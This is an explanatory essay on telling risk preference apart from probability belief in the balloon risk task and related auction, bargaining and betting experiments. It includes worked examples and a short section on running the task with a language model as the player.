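# Telling risk preference apart from probability belief in sequential gambles, in people and language models

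## What is the difference between disliking risk and expecting the worst?

In a sequential gamble, each step either adds to a pot or ends the game and wipes the pot out, and the player chooses when to stop. Many dice and card games work this way, as do several laboratory tests that psychologists use to measure willingness to take risks. The score on such a test is usually some version of how far the player went. That score depends on both the player's risk attitude, meaning how she trades average payoff against spread when the odds are fixed, and her beliefs about the odds.

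Suppose Rosa and Peter each pump air into a balloon on a screen. Every pump adds five cents to a pot, and a burst wipes out the pot. Both stop at 43 pumps. Rosa knows the exact odds and that pumping further would pay more on average, but she stops because she prefers a 66% chance of $2.15 to a 50% chance of $3.20. Peter does not mind risk and wants the highest average payoff, but he stops at 43 because he thinks the balloon will burst early. An experimenter who records only the number of pumps would give them the same score.

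### The balloon task

Psychologists run this game as the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, or BART, which Carl Lejuez and colleagues introduced in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002). More than 1,100 papers had cited theirs by the middle of 2020, as De Groot (2020) notes in *Burst Beliefs*, a review of the task's problems. The task descends from a 1966 experiment by Slovic, which Lejuez describes in *Aligning Data Collection with Multi-dimensional Construct Definitions* (2017). Slovic's players faced ten switches, nine safe and one a "disaster", and earned a spoonful of candy for each safe switch. They could work out the odds because they knew exactly one switch was bad. The balloon task has the same structure, but players aren't told the odds.

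The player sees a small balloon, a button that pumps it and a button that collects the money. Each pump adds 5 cents to a temporary bank. Collecting moves the money in the temporary bank to a permanent one, a burst wipes it out, and either way a new balloon appears. For each balloon, the computer starts with a hidden list of the numbers 1 to 128 and removes one at random at each pump. The balloon bursts when the number 1 is removed. The chance of a burst is therefore 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second if the balloon is still whole, and so on up to certainty on the 128th.

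This procedure is equivalent to choosing the burst point from 1 to 128 with equal probability. The balloon has to survive each of k pumps in turn, so its survival probability, S(k), is 127/128 × 126/127 × … × (128 − k)/(129 − k), which cancels to (128 − k)/128. At 43 pumps, this is 85/128, or about 66%.

The original experiment had 90 balloons, thirty in each of three colours. Orange balloons burst within 8 pumps, yellow within 32 and blue within 128. Later researchers have mostly kept only the blue kind, typically using 30 of them. De Groot reports that Lejuez and colleagues generated random sets of burst points until one averaged 64 overall and within every block of ten balloons, then gave that set to everybody, so the original burst points were not quite independent draws. Other laboratories draw a new number each time, as Mata, Hau and colleagues (2012) did in *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated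 with Risk Taking in the Balloon Analogue Risk*, a genetic study of 322 adults.

Experimenters usually tell players very little of this. In the original task, players knew the pay per pump and the number of balloons but nothing about the burst points. Mata and colleagues told players that a balloon could burst anywhere between the first pump and the point where it filled the screen, and left them to discover the rest. *The moderating role of legal emotions in the relationship between sensation seeking* (2025) is one exception, since it gave players the range of 1 to 128 during practice.

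The standard score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Burst balloons are excluded because they don't show where the player would have stopped. This biases the score downward, because balloons with higher targets burst more often and so are excluded more often. If a player aims for 30 pumps on half of her balloons and 90 on the other half, her average target is 60, but her expected score is about 47. A later version, the automatic BART, avoids this bias by having players type in a target before the balloon inflates.

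### Why 64 pumps pay best

A player who plans to stop at k pumps wins k pumps' worth of money with probability (128 − k)/128, and otherwise wins nothing. Her expected payoff, in units of one pump's pay, is

k(128 − k)/128 = 32 − (k − 64)²/128.

The squared term can only lower the average payoff, and it is zero at k = 64. So 64 pumps is the best plan for anyone who cares only about the average, which is then 32 pumps' pay, or $1.60, per balloon.

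| Planned stop | Chance the balloon survives | Pot if it does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 80% | $1.30 | $1.04 |
| 43 | 66% | $2.15 | $1.43 |
| 54 | 58% | $2.70 | $1.56 |
| 64 | 50% | $3.20 | $1.60 |
| 85 | 34% | $4.25 | $1.43 |

Expected earnings change very little near the optimum of 64 pumps. Missing it by ten pumps costs about 4 cents a balloon, and the 64th pump itself adds less than a tenth of a cent on average. Nobody is going to find the optimum from experience alone in thirty balloons. Rosa and Peter, who stop at 43 pumps, each give up 17 cents a balloon compared with stopping at 64.

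Most people give up more than that. De Groot puts the typical score on the original task between 26 and 35. Strong risk aversion could explain such scores, but she lists several other possible explanations: players may get tired of clicking, want to go home, lose interest in another five cents once the pot has grown, or not yet have learned where the balloons tend to burst.

### Belief, utility and weighting

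The standard terms for sorting these explanations come from decision theory, and a coin flip that pays $4 for heads and nothing for tails is enough to introduce most of them.

A player's *subjective probability* for an event is how likely she thinks it is, regardless of its true frequency. Most people would put the chance of heads in a coin flip at 50%, but someone who suspects the coin is biased might put it at 25%.

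A *utility function*, u, gives the value a player puts on each outcome. Rosa's is the square root of the money in dollars, so u($1) = 1 and u($4) = 2, which means $4 is only twice as good to her as $1. *Expected utility* is the average of these values, weighted by the subjective probability of each outcome. For Rosa, the flip's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as the utility of a sure $1. She would therefore trade the flip, which pays $2 on average, for any sure amount above $1. Economists call that sure $1 her *certainty equivalent*, and they call a player *risk-averse* when her certainty equivalent is lower than the average payoff.

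Peter values every dollar equally. If he suspects the coin is biased and gives himself a 25% chance of winning $4, he prices the flip at 0.25 × $4, which is also $1. If he learned that the coin was fair, his price would double to $2.

*Probability weighting* turns a probability into a larger or smaller decision weight. A third player, Wanda, agrees that the coin is fair and values every dollar equally, but she squares each probability of winning before she uses it. A 50% chance gets a weight of 25%, so she too will pay $1. Her arithmetic looks just like Peter's, but she is not mistaken about the coin and would say, if asked, that the chance of heads is 50%. Weighting is a second kind of risk attitude, alongside the curve of the utility function.

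Finally, *ambiguity attitude* is liking or disliking unknown odds compared with equally favourable known ones. For example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. Drawing red wins $10. Someone averse to ambiguity might pay $4 to draw from the first urn but only $3 to draw from the second, and would offer the same prices if black won instead. No single belief about the second urn explains both $3 offers, because red and black can't both have a probability below one half. De Groot credits the economist Knight (1921) with the distinction between known and unknown odds, and Ellsberg (1961) with the finding that people prefer known odds.

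Suppose Rosa, Peter and Wanda each play the balloon game. Rosa knows the true odds and multiplies them by the square root of the pot, so she values stopping at 43 pumps at 0.97 and stopping at 64 at 0.89. Peter wrongly believes that the computer draws two numbers from 1 to 128 and bursts the balloon at the lower one. He therefore puts his chance of surviving 43 pumps at 0.66 × 0.66, or 44%, and expects an average of 95 cents from stopping at 43 and 80 cents from stopping at 64. Wanda knows there is one draw but squares its survival probability, so she gets the same values as Peter. The best stop for all three is 43, so the stopping point alone cannot show which of them is playing.

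Ambiguity makes it even harder to tell disliking risk from expecting the worst. A player in the usual version starts out with unknown odds, much like those of the second urn, and she may stop early simply because she dislikes not knowing them. She learns a little from each balloon, so the odds become less unknown, at a pace that differs from player to player. *Adaptations of the balloon analog risk task for neuroimaging settings*, a 2023 systematic review, lists as one of the task's limitations that it is unclear whether players are choosing under known or unknown odds.

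### Why it matters which one it is

If Peter is told how the computer really picks the burst point, he will move to 64 pumps and earn 17 cents more per balloon. His stop at 43 was an error by his own standards. Telling Rosa the same thing won't change her choice, because she already knew it. She would move only if the bet or her preferences changed. For example, a rule that let her keep a tenth of the pot when the balloon burst would take her from 43 pumps to 54. Whether she ought to move at all is a separate question, since she is already getting what she prefers.

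Researchers often overlook this distinction. *Background uncertainty does not increase risk aversion in decision making* (2024) used pumps as a measure of "risk preferences", although players did not know that the maximum was 128. *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* (2026) also hid the burst point and interpreted more pumps as greater willingness to take risks. Mata and colleagues found that carriers of one variant of a dopamine gene pumped 31.6 times on average, compared with 34.2 for everyone else, and attributed the gap to differences in sensitivity to reward. They found no clear sign that the groups reacted differently to bursts or learned at different speeds. But they did not ask participants where the balloons were likely to burst, and the same small gap could have arisen if the carriers began with more pessimistic expectations.

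We probably can't assume that players work out the true odds for themselves. In *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task*, Fricke, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave people 60 balloons in each of two sessions. The balloons came in three colours, with maximum burst points of 16, 32 and 64, and the players' earnings depended on the difference. When asked afterwards to match the colours to the burst points, 20% got all three right for the first session and 33% for the second. Random guessing would give about 17%.

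Lejuez cites a correlation of 0.77 between scores from two sittings within two weeks, which is respectable for a behavioural test. But either a fixed dislike of risk or a fixed expectation that balloons burst early would make scores this stable. The task's links to real-life behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. Lejuez and colleagues found that people who pumped more also reported more addictive, unhealthy and unsafe behaviour, but a person may smoke because she accepts the danger or because she underrates it.

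The difference matters most clearly when the goal is treatment. *Neural mechanisms of uncertain decision-making in anxious adolescents* (2026) used a balloon task with a hidden burst point. An anxious teenager may stop early in such a task because a loss would feel terrible or because she is sure one is coming. Evidence about how often losses actually happen might change her behavior in the second case, but would not in the first.

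Hevey, Thomas and colleagues (2017) came closer to separating the two in *Clinical Depression and Punishment Sensitivity on the BART*. They told all their players that burst points ran from 1 to 128 and that 64 was the best number in the long run, then had them type targets for 20 balloons. Thirty people without depression averaged 63.25, far above the usual 26 to 35. Typing a target also removes the tedium of clicking and the bias in the score, so the higher average cannot be attributed to the information alone. The advice does not seem to have been essential either. De Groot cites two studies in which players typed targets and saw every balloon's burst point afterwards but got no recommendation, and they still averaged 61.9 and 58.5.

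The thirty patients with major depression had the same instructions and averaged 50.83 pumps. That looks like an attitude that correct information failed to change, and Hevey and colleagues read it as heightened sensitivity to punishment. But the patients began near the optimum, at 59 pumps over the first five balloons, and then dropped to 43 over the next five. After a burst they cut their next target by 13.7 pumps on average, against 4.35 in the comparison group. Nobody asked the patients why, so it is unclear whether the losses hurt them more or they took each burst as a sign that the next balloon would burst early too, despite the instructions.

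The University of Basel's *Archive for April, 2021* summarises two experiments, with 772 and 632 people, in which Steiner and Frey redesigned the balloon task to give players more accurate beliefs about the best stopping point. The players' beliefs did improve, but their scores agreed no better with other measures of risk preference, so wrong beliefs are evidently not the only thing that distorts the scores.

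### A language model as the player

An experimenter can give a language model the same game by writing the rules and the current pot into a prompt and asking it to pump or collect. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software samples an answer from those probabilities, so the same prompt may produce "pump" on one run and "collect" on the next. Each balloon normally gets a fresh context, so nothing carries over from earlier balloons unless the experimenter pastes it in. A hundred runs are therefore more like a hundred first balloons than one person's long session. Nobody pays the model the five cents, which exist only as words in the prompt.

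Here, a model's "beliefs" and "preferences" are ways to describe and predict its outputs, and using these terms doesn't require a view on whether anything inside the model deserves them. Its belief might be the probability it gives when asked how likely the balloon is to survive 43 pumps, or the survival probability that best predicts its choices, and the two may differ. Its risk attitude is a pattern in its choices once the odds are fixed. The practical difference between Rosa and Peter also applies to models. If a model collects at 43 because its choices track too low a survival probability, stating the true odds in the prompt should move it towards 64. If it collects at 43 even when given the right odds, a developer who wants different behaviour has to change the instructions or the training.

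## Why does a stopping point reveal neither belief nor risk attitude?

Ann, Ben and Cara play the balloon game, and all three stop at 43 pumps.

Ann has Rosa's square-root utility and knows the true probability of surviving k pumps, (128 − k)/128. Cara, like Peter, values every dollar equally, and her survival probability is always the square of Ann's. Ben also values every dollar equally, but he thinks the burst point is equally likely to be any pump from 1 to 86. He gives the balloon a 50% chance of surviving 43 pumps, compared with Cara's 44% and Ann's 66%.

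A plan to stop at k pumps is worth the chance of surviving k pumps times the utility of the pot. Constant factors don't affect which plan is best, so each player is looking for the k that makes one of these as large as possible:

- Ann: (128 − k) × √k
- Ben: (86 − k) × k
- Cara: (128 − k)² × k

Ben is multiplying two numbers that add up to 86, and their product is largest when they are equal, at 43. Cara's expression is the square of Ann's, so both peak at the same place. Calculus puts the peak at 128/3, or about 42.7, and 43 is the best whole number. (Ann's expression is 557.34 at 42 pumps, 557.38 at 43 and 557.19 at 44.)

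A single pump shows why such different players stop at the same point. After 42 pumps, one more adds 2.4% to the pot. Ben and Cara both put the chance of a burst at 2.3%, so the pump is just worth making. Ann thinks the chance is only half that, about 1.2%, but 2.4% more money gives her only about 1.2% more utility, so the pump is just worth making for her too. By the 44th pump, the risk outweighs the gain for all three. Players stop when the chance of a burst exceeds the proportional gain in utility, so halving both doesn't change the stopping point.

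### Why no payoff schedule separates Ann from Cara

Write S(k) for a player's survival probability, r(k) for the pot after k pumps and u for her utility function, with u(0) = 0. If a burst pays nothing, a plan to stop at k is worth

V(k) = S(k) × u(r(k)).

For any number c above 0, another player could have survival probability S(k)^c and utility u^c. She would value the same plan at V(k)^c. Raising non-negative numbers to a positive power doesn't change their order, so she ranks every plan exactly as the original player does. Her survival probability still starts at 1 and never rises, so her belief is coherent, and her utility still increases with money.

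Cara is what Ann becomes when c = 2. Other values of c give players who look even less like Ann:

| c | Chance of surviving 43 pumps | Utility of r dollars | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 81% | fourth root of r | more risk-averse than Ann |
| 1 (Ann) | 66% | square root of r | risk-averse |
| 2 (Cara) | 44% | r | risk-neutral |
| 4 | 19% | r squared | risk-seeking |

The player in the last row loves risk and expects four balloons in five to burst by the 43rd pump, but she makes the same choices as Ann.

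The argument holds for any r(k). An experimenter can pay more or less per pump, or let the pot grow faster as the balloon gets bigger, and Ann and Cara will still stop at the same pump. Watching them pump by pump doesn't tell them apart either. Once the balloon has survived j pumps, each player divides her survival probabilities by her own S(j), and Cara's revised probabilities are still the squares of Ann's.

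Ben is different, because no power of (128 − k)/128 gives (86 − k)/86. His best plan is the same as theirs, but his ranking of the other plans isn't:

| Planned stop | Value to Ann (utility) | Value to Cara | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.84 | $0.71 | $0.77 |
| 43 | 0.97 | $0.95 | $1.08 |
| 64 | 0.89 | $0.80 | $0.82 |
| 68 | 0.86 | $0.75 | $0.71 |
| 85 | 0.69 | $0.48 | $0.05 |

Given a choice between stopping at 20 pumps and stopping at 68, Ben chooses 20 and Ann and Cara choose 68. A new payoff schedule can also separate Ben from the other two. If the pot is a tenth of a cent times the square of the number of pumps, Ann and Cara both move to 64 and Ben moves to 57. Yet Ben and Cara expect the average balloon to burst at almost the same point (43.5 pumps for him, 43.2 for her). Their beliefs differ in shape because Cara thinks a few balloons will get past 86 pumps and Ben thinks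 none will.

### The same problem in auctions and bargaining

Economists met this problem in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit, just as stopping earlier is more likely to save the pot but leaves a smaller one. Losers get nothing, so a bid is worth the chance of winning times the utility of the profit, as in the balloon formula.

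People in laboratory auctions tend to bid more than risk-neutral theory predicts, and economists have often attributed this to risk aversion. Armantier and Treich (2006), in *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, credit Cox, Smith and Walker (1985) with noticing that applying a power function to the chance of winning would produce the same bids as risk aversion. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, fitted both explanations to data from their own experiment and found the probability-weighting one "essentially equivalent to risk aversion".

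Armantier and Treich repeated that experiment. In one treatment, 40 people bid in pairs over 15 rounds for prizes worth up to $11. If the bidders knew their true chances, their bids implied a utility of profit raised to the power 0.389, which is quite risk-averse. If they were risk-neutral, the same bids implied that they treated a chance P of winning as P to the power 2.45. This is close to the 2.57 that the power argument predicts, because raising the utility function to the power 1/0.389, or 2.57, makes it linear in profit, and the probability must then be raised to the same power.

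Armantier and Treich also asked everyone to predict the chance of winning with various bids, and paid for accuracy. The bidders were too pessimistic. When the analysis used these predictions instead of the true chances, the bidders' risk-aversion coefficient (0 for a risk-neutral bidder) fell from 0.61 to about 0.25, and a version of the model that let bidders differ from one another put it just below 0.2 for the last five rounds. Another 40 people saw their true chances after each round. By the last three rounds they were bidding $5.29 on average for an $11 prize, compared with $6.57 in the group without this feedback and $5 in the risk-neutral equilibrium. The data still rejected pure risk neutrality, but much of what had looked like dislike of risk was evidently pessimism. The more risk-averse bidders also tended to be more pessimistic, so one person can easily have both traits.

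Bargaining experiments raise a similar difficulty. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) worked through a case with six types of proposer. Each type cares either only about its own payoff or equally about both players' payoffs, and holds one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half. With $10 to split, a selfish proposer who thinks even a tiny offer has a 50% chance of being accepted offers $2.50, but selfish proposers with the other two beliefs offer $5 because they expect low offers to be rejected.

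Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues point out in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that most research on insurance and betting uses expected utility theory, in which people's attitudes to risk can vary because of their utility or their beliefs. To separate the two, researchers usually assume that everyone's beliefs are correct and attribute the remaining variation to preferences. Manski thinks this assumption is often wildly implausible, since ordinary people trying to learn the true odds are as limited by data as economists are. An experimenter who assumed that Cara's beliefs were correct would call her risk-averse.

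### Paying something for a burst

Suppose the player gets a consolation prize, b, when the balloon bursts. A plan to stop at k is now worth

S(k) × u(r(k)) + (1 − S(k)) × u(b) = u(b) + S(k) × [u(r(k)) − u(b)].

The first term, u(b), is the same for every plan, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest is a probability times a value, as before, except that the value is now measured up from the prize instead of from zero. *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (2026) has the same structure for bidders who keep a known outside option when they lose, since a higher bid raises the chance of winning but reduces the surplus.

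So the power argument still works if the prize never changes. With a prize of $1, Ann's double has Cara's belief and a utility of (√r − 1)² for any pot r above $1, and −(√r − 1)² for any smaller pot. The double ranks every plan as Ann does, whatever the pots are.

But this double's utility function was chosen to fit a $1 prize. A $2 prize would require a different utility function, and a player has only one. An experimenter can therefore separate belief from utility by changing the prize from balloon to balloon, provided the players understand that the prize is unrelated to when the balloon bursts.

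The original three separate as soon as there is any sizeable prize. With 20 pumps' worth, or $1, Ann maximises (128 − k)(√k − √20), which peaks at about 67. Cara maximises (128 − k)²(k − 20), which peaks at 56, and Ben maximises (86 − k)(k − 20), which peaks at 53. Other prizes give the following stops:

| Prize for a burst | Ann | Cara | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| $0.50 | 59 | 49 | 48 |
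| $1.00 | 67 | 56 | 53 |
| $2.00 | 80 | 69 | 63 |

Ann's stopping point moves the most because she was stopping early to protect her first dollar, which is worth far more to her than the third. Without a prize, she loses that dollar along with the rest if the balloon bursts. A $1 prize guarantees it, and above $1 her utility is much closer to a straight line. Ben and Cara also have less to lose when there is a prize, but they still expect the balloon to burst early.

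In practice, it would be much easier to tell Ann from the two pessimists than to tell the pessimists apart. With the $1 prize, Cara would lose only a third of a cent per balloon by stopping at Ben's 53, but about 3.6 cents by stopping at Ann's 67. Real players' stops vary by far more than three pumps from one balloon to the next, so telling Ben from Cara would take many balloons or larger prizes.

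### What the varied payoffs measure

It's easier to see what these payoffs reveal if the experimenter fixes the number of pumps at 64 and varies only the money. Suppose Ann will get $9 if the balloon survives and $4 if it bursts. The experimenter proposes cutting the $4 to $1 and asks how large the $9 would have to become to make up for it. Ann says $16. The experimenter then starts from $16 and $4, makes the same cut, and asks again. Ann says $25. Cara's answers are $18 and then $27.

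In both questions, the payoff after a burst falls from $4 to $1, at the same odds. The two raises must therefore be worth the same utility to the player, whatever she thinks those odds are. Ann needs a $7 raise the first time and a $9 raise the second, so each extra dollar is worth less to her as the amounts grow. Cara needs a $9 raise both times, so her utility is linear.

Once the experimenter knows the utility function, they can work out the odds from the size of the raise. Cara wants $9 for giving up $3, so she must give a burst three times as much weight as survival, or 75% against 25%. For Ann, going from $9 to $16 adds one unit of utility (√16 − √9), the same as going from $1 to $4, so she must give survival and a burst 50% each.

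This is the tradeoff method, from Wakker and Deneffe's (1996) *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities when Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. It measures utility even when the player distorts the probabilities or doesn't know them. Wakker and Deneffe tried it on gambles over money and over years of life. People were more risk-averse about years of life, but their utility curved similarly in both cases, so the extra caution apparently came from something other than utility, such as how they weighted the probabilities.

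Varied payoffs identify a player's utility and the weight she gives to survival, but they can't show whether that weight is her belief or a transformation of it. The 25% in Cara's calculation is her belief. Wanda knows that the true chance is 50% but squares it, so she would also answer $18 and $27 and move to 56 pumps for a $1 prize. The weight could also reflect state-dependent utility, meaning that a dollar is worth more or less to a player depending on whether the balloon has burst.

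Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, describe the same problem in insurance. If customers act as though a 3% risk were 7%, they may be wrong about the risk or overweighting it. The two explanations can't be told apart when there are only two outcomes and the same one is always worse.

Changing which outcome is worse can help separate belief from probability weighting. In the usual theory of weighting, the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among the other outcomes, while a belief doesn't. Suppose a bet pays $1 only if the balloon bursts within 64 pumps. Cara thinks a burst has a 75% chance and will pay up to 75 cents. Wanda thinks it has a 50% chance, squares that probability, and will pay up to 25 cents. The ordinary balloon game doesn't include such a bet, because survival always pays better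 than a burst.

Barseghyan and colleagues propose using people who insure against two different losses, since their choice of deductibles determines which loss would cost them more. They simulated 5,000 customers who misjudged the risks and 5,000 who weighted them. The correlation between the two deductibles was 0.05 among those who misjudged the risks and 0.70 among those who weighted them, because the weights gave them a reason to keep the two deductibles equal. Even the misperception model that best fit the weighters' choices produced a correlation of only 0.03, so at least in simulation, no set of mistaken beliefs could reproduce the weighters' pattern. The test requires a good estimate of the true risks.

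### Why a fitted model may seem to succeed

Researchers often fit a model to choices from the ordinary balloon task, where a burst pays nothing, and report separate estimates of a player's beliefs and her risk attitude. Since the choices can't separate the two, the separation must come from something else in the model.

An assumption about beliefs can lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Suppose she assumes that players consider all burst points equally likely up to some maximum, and that their utility is some power of money. She then observes how Cara ranks every possible plan. The fit will give a maximum of 128 and a square-root utility, which are Ann's belief and utility. The researcher will report that Cara is risk-averse and has accurate beliefs. Both claims are false, because the researcher's assumption ruled out Cara's actual belief.

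The rule for random choice can have the same effect. People don't choose the same way every time, so a model has to turn values into choice probabilities. The most common rule is softmax, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their values times a sensitivity parameter. The probabilities therefore depend on the size of the differences as well as the ranking, so squaring the values changes them. At a sensitivity of 10, with money in dollars, Ann picks 43 pumps over 64 about 69% of the time and Cara does so 81% of the time.

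That doesn't easily tell them apart, because nobody knows Cara's sensitivity in advance. If it is 5.35, she also picks 43 over 64 about 69% of the time. She then picks 43 over 20 on 78.0% of occasions, compared with 78.6% for Ann, and 43 over 85 on 92.5%, compared with 94.3% for Ann. Reliably detecting the gap in that last choice would take well over a thousand repetitions. Even then, the gap is evidence about Ann and Cara only if softmax describes their mistakes exactly.

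Armantier and Treich used a different rule, in which the odds of choosing one bid over another depend on the ratio of their values, raised to a power set by a noise parameter. Under this rule the gap disappears, because doubling the noise parameter cancels the squaring and makes Cara's choice probabilities match Ann's for every pair of plans. Armantier and Treich point out that the noise, risk-aversion and weighting parameters can change together in this way without affecting any choice probability, so they could not estimate both risk aversion and weighting from the bids alone.

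The two sensitivities, 10 and 5.35, aren't comparable because Ann's values are in square roots of dollars and Cara's are in dollars. *Psychological parameters have units* uses this kind of dimensional analysis to explain why estimates of risk aversion and sensitivity are strongly correlated in fitted models. The units of the sensitivity parameter depend on the risk-aversion parameter.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) fitted a softmax model to simulated choices to test how well the fit could recover the known parameters behind them. The model has separate parameters for beliefs, utilities and sensitivity, and it sets the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 to fix the scale. The fit recovered sensitivity well, with the true value inside the 90% interval in 45 of 50 simulations. But the choices barely narrowed the prior ranges for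 beliefs and utilities, because a change in one could almost offset a change in the other.

A standard check on the software did not detect this problem. The check tests whether each parameter's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, and very wide intervals can pass it. Adding gambles with stated odds made the utilities identifiable in principle, but for the same total number of choices it narrowed their intervals by less than 1%.

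Helzner also cites two warnings from economists about rules for random choice. Wilcox (2011) argued that sensitivities from different sets of gambles aren't comparable unless the researcher rescales utility for each set. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) showed that in some common models, raising the risk-aversion parameter can increase the probability of choosing the riskier option. A researcher who has fitted a softmax model to balloon choices can test how much the results depend on that rule by refitting the model with the ratio rule and leaving the beliefs free. If Ann's description and Cara's then fit equally well, the earlier difference between them came from the softmax rule.

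## When can no set of choices separate belief from value?

A balloon player picks from a short menu of bets. A plan to stop at 43 pumps pays $2.15 if the burst point is above 43 and nothing otherwise, and every other plan has the same form. An experimenter could offer a much longer menu, with any amount of money on any burst point, and ask the player to rank all the bets. Between the 1920s and the 1960s, Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann showed how preferences over a rich enough set of bets determine a single subjective probability for each event. But their results also depend on a premise about the prizes that no bet can test.

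### From preferences to a probability

Suppose a machine pumps a balloon 26 times and Ann only bets on the result. She knows the balloon has about an 80% chance of surviving. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth, 2019) explains how an experimenter could recover that probability from Ann's choices, using a method that Ramsey sketched in 1926.

The experimenter first looks for an event that Ann treats as having even odds. If she doesn't care whether a $4 prize is on heads or on tails, she must think that heads has a probability of one half. The experimenter can then use bets on the coin to find her utility function, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit, by comparing raises in the prizes, as Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method does.

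Finally, the experimenter asks what sure amount is as good as a bet on the balloon. In general, if a sure m is as good as a bet that pays b when event E happens and w when it doesn't, then

p(E) = [u(m) − u(w)] / [u(b) − u(w)].

Ann says that $2.54 for certain is as good as a gamble that pays $4 if the balloon survives. The square roots of the two amounts are 1.59 and 2, so her probability that it survives is 1.59/2, or about 80%.

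In 1954, Savage derived probability and utility together from a ranking of all possible bets. He reasoned that a player who would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another must think the first event more likely. Suppose Ann would rather bet on a burst within 26 pumps than on 203 tickets in a fair lottery of 1,000, with a $1 prize either way, but would rather bet on 204 tickets than on the burst. Her probability of a burst within 26 pumps is then between 20.3% and 20.4%, and a lottery with more tickets would narrow the range further. Savage's proof requires that the player can divide the world into ever smaller pieces, for example by adding more and more tickets to the lottery.

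Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 version assumes lotteries with known odds and allows lottery tickets as prizes. An experimenter can then ask Ann what known chance of winning a prize she considers as good as winning the same prize if the balloon bursts. Her answer, here 20%, is her *matching probability*.

The balloon game leaves out nearly all of these bets. With only two prizes, $1 and nothing, there are 2^128 bets on where a balloon bursts, and the game offers about 128 plans. The missing bets include those on an early burst, those on a middle range, and comparisons between the balloon and a lottery. Ann, Ben and Cara all stop at 43 pumps, but a prize for a burst between the 44th pump and the 64th would tell them apart, because Ann gives that a 16% chance, Cara 19% and Ben 24%.

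### How one belief can replace another

Suppose someone has now told Peter the true odds, so he thinks the balloon has a 20% chance of bursting within 26 pumps. He values every dollar equally. Dora thinks the chance is 50%, but a burst upsets her, and she enjoys money so much less when she is upset that a dollar after a burst is worth only a quarter as much to her as it would be otherwise.

| | Peter | Dora |
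|---|---|---|
| Probability of a burst | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Utility of a dollar after a burst | 1 | 0.4 |
| Utility of a dollar if the balloon survives | 1 | 1.6 |

If a bet pays x dollars after a burst and y dollars otherwise, Peter values it at 0.2x + 0.8y. Dora values it at 0.5 × 0.4x + 0.5 × 1.6y, which is the same number. So they rank every bet on this balloon identically, and each will pay 20 cents for a ticket that returns $1 after a burst.

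Any other belief would fit Peter's choices equally well, provided it doesn't rule out something he thinks possible. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the utility of every prize in each state by that state's old probability divided by its new one. Here the factors are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. An experimenter can detect the power transformation that turns Ann into Cara by varying the prize for a burst, but no change in the payoffs can reveal this rescaling.

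The theorems hold for Dora's choices. They give a unique probability among the descriptions in which each prize is worth the same in every state, and the description of this kind that fits Dora's choices is Peter's. Savage's axioms and Anscombe and Aumann's require a player to rank prizes the same way in every state, which Dora does, since she always prefers more money. Tsakas points out that an experimenter can test whether the ranking stays the same, but this doesn't show that each prize is worth the same in every state.

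Paying Dora for an accurate forecast won't separate her belief from her values either. Under a quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster gets a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of her error. Money is worth less to Dora after a burst, so she cares less about the penalty then and reports a lower chance of a burst than she believes. Her reported odds of a burst are her true odds times the ratio of money's utility after a burst to its utility after survival. That is 1 × 0.4/1.6, or one to four, which is a probability of 20%, the same as her matching probability.

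Deciding what counts as "the same prize" can also be hard. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. In a balloon version, Peter would receive tokens, each worth $1 if the balloon survives and $4 if it bursts. His choices between token bets would imply a 50% chance of a burst, while his choices between dollar bets would imply 20%. Both sets of choices satisfy the axioms. Dollars seem the obvious unit only because we have assumed that Peter cares equally about a dollar in both cases.

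### Players who mind the burst itself

Disliking a burst doesn't have to change the value of money. Emma knows the true odds and values every dollar equally, but she hates the bang as much as she would hate losing $2.10, or 42 pumps' worth. When she plays the ordinary game, she maximises

(128 − k) × (k + 42),

which peaks at exactly 43. She therefore stops where Ann, Ben and Cara do, although her belief is correct and her utility for money is a straight line.

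Side bets would reveal Emma's belief. If a machine does the pumping, the bang is equally unpleasant whichever bet she holds, so it doesn't affect which one she prefers. She pays 20 cents for the burst ticket because she thinks the chance of a burst is 20%. Tsakas notes that the belief revealed by bets changes only when the value of extra money in a state changes, not when a constant is added to that state's utility.

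Most people who dislike the burst in a laboratory game are probably more like Emma than Dora, since it's hard to see why a cartoon balloon bursting would make a dollar worth a quarter as much to them. But hidden side payments could have a similar, milder effect. If a friend has promised to pay Ann $20 after a burst, another dollar then is worth less to her, so her bets will make a burst look less likely than she thinks it is.

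### Looking for evidence beyond bets

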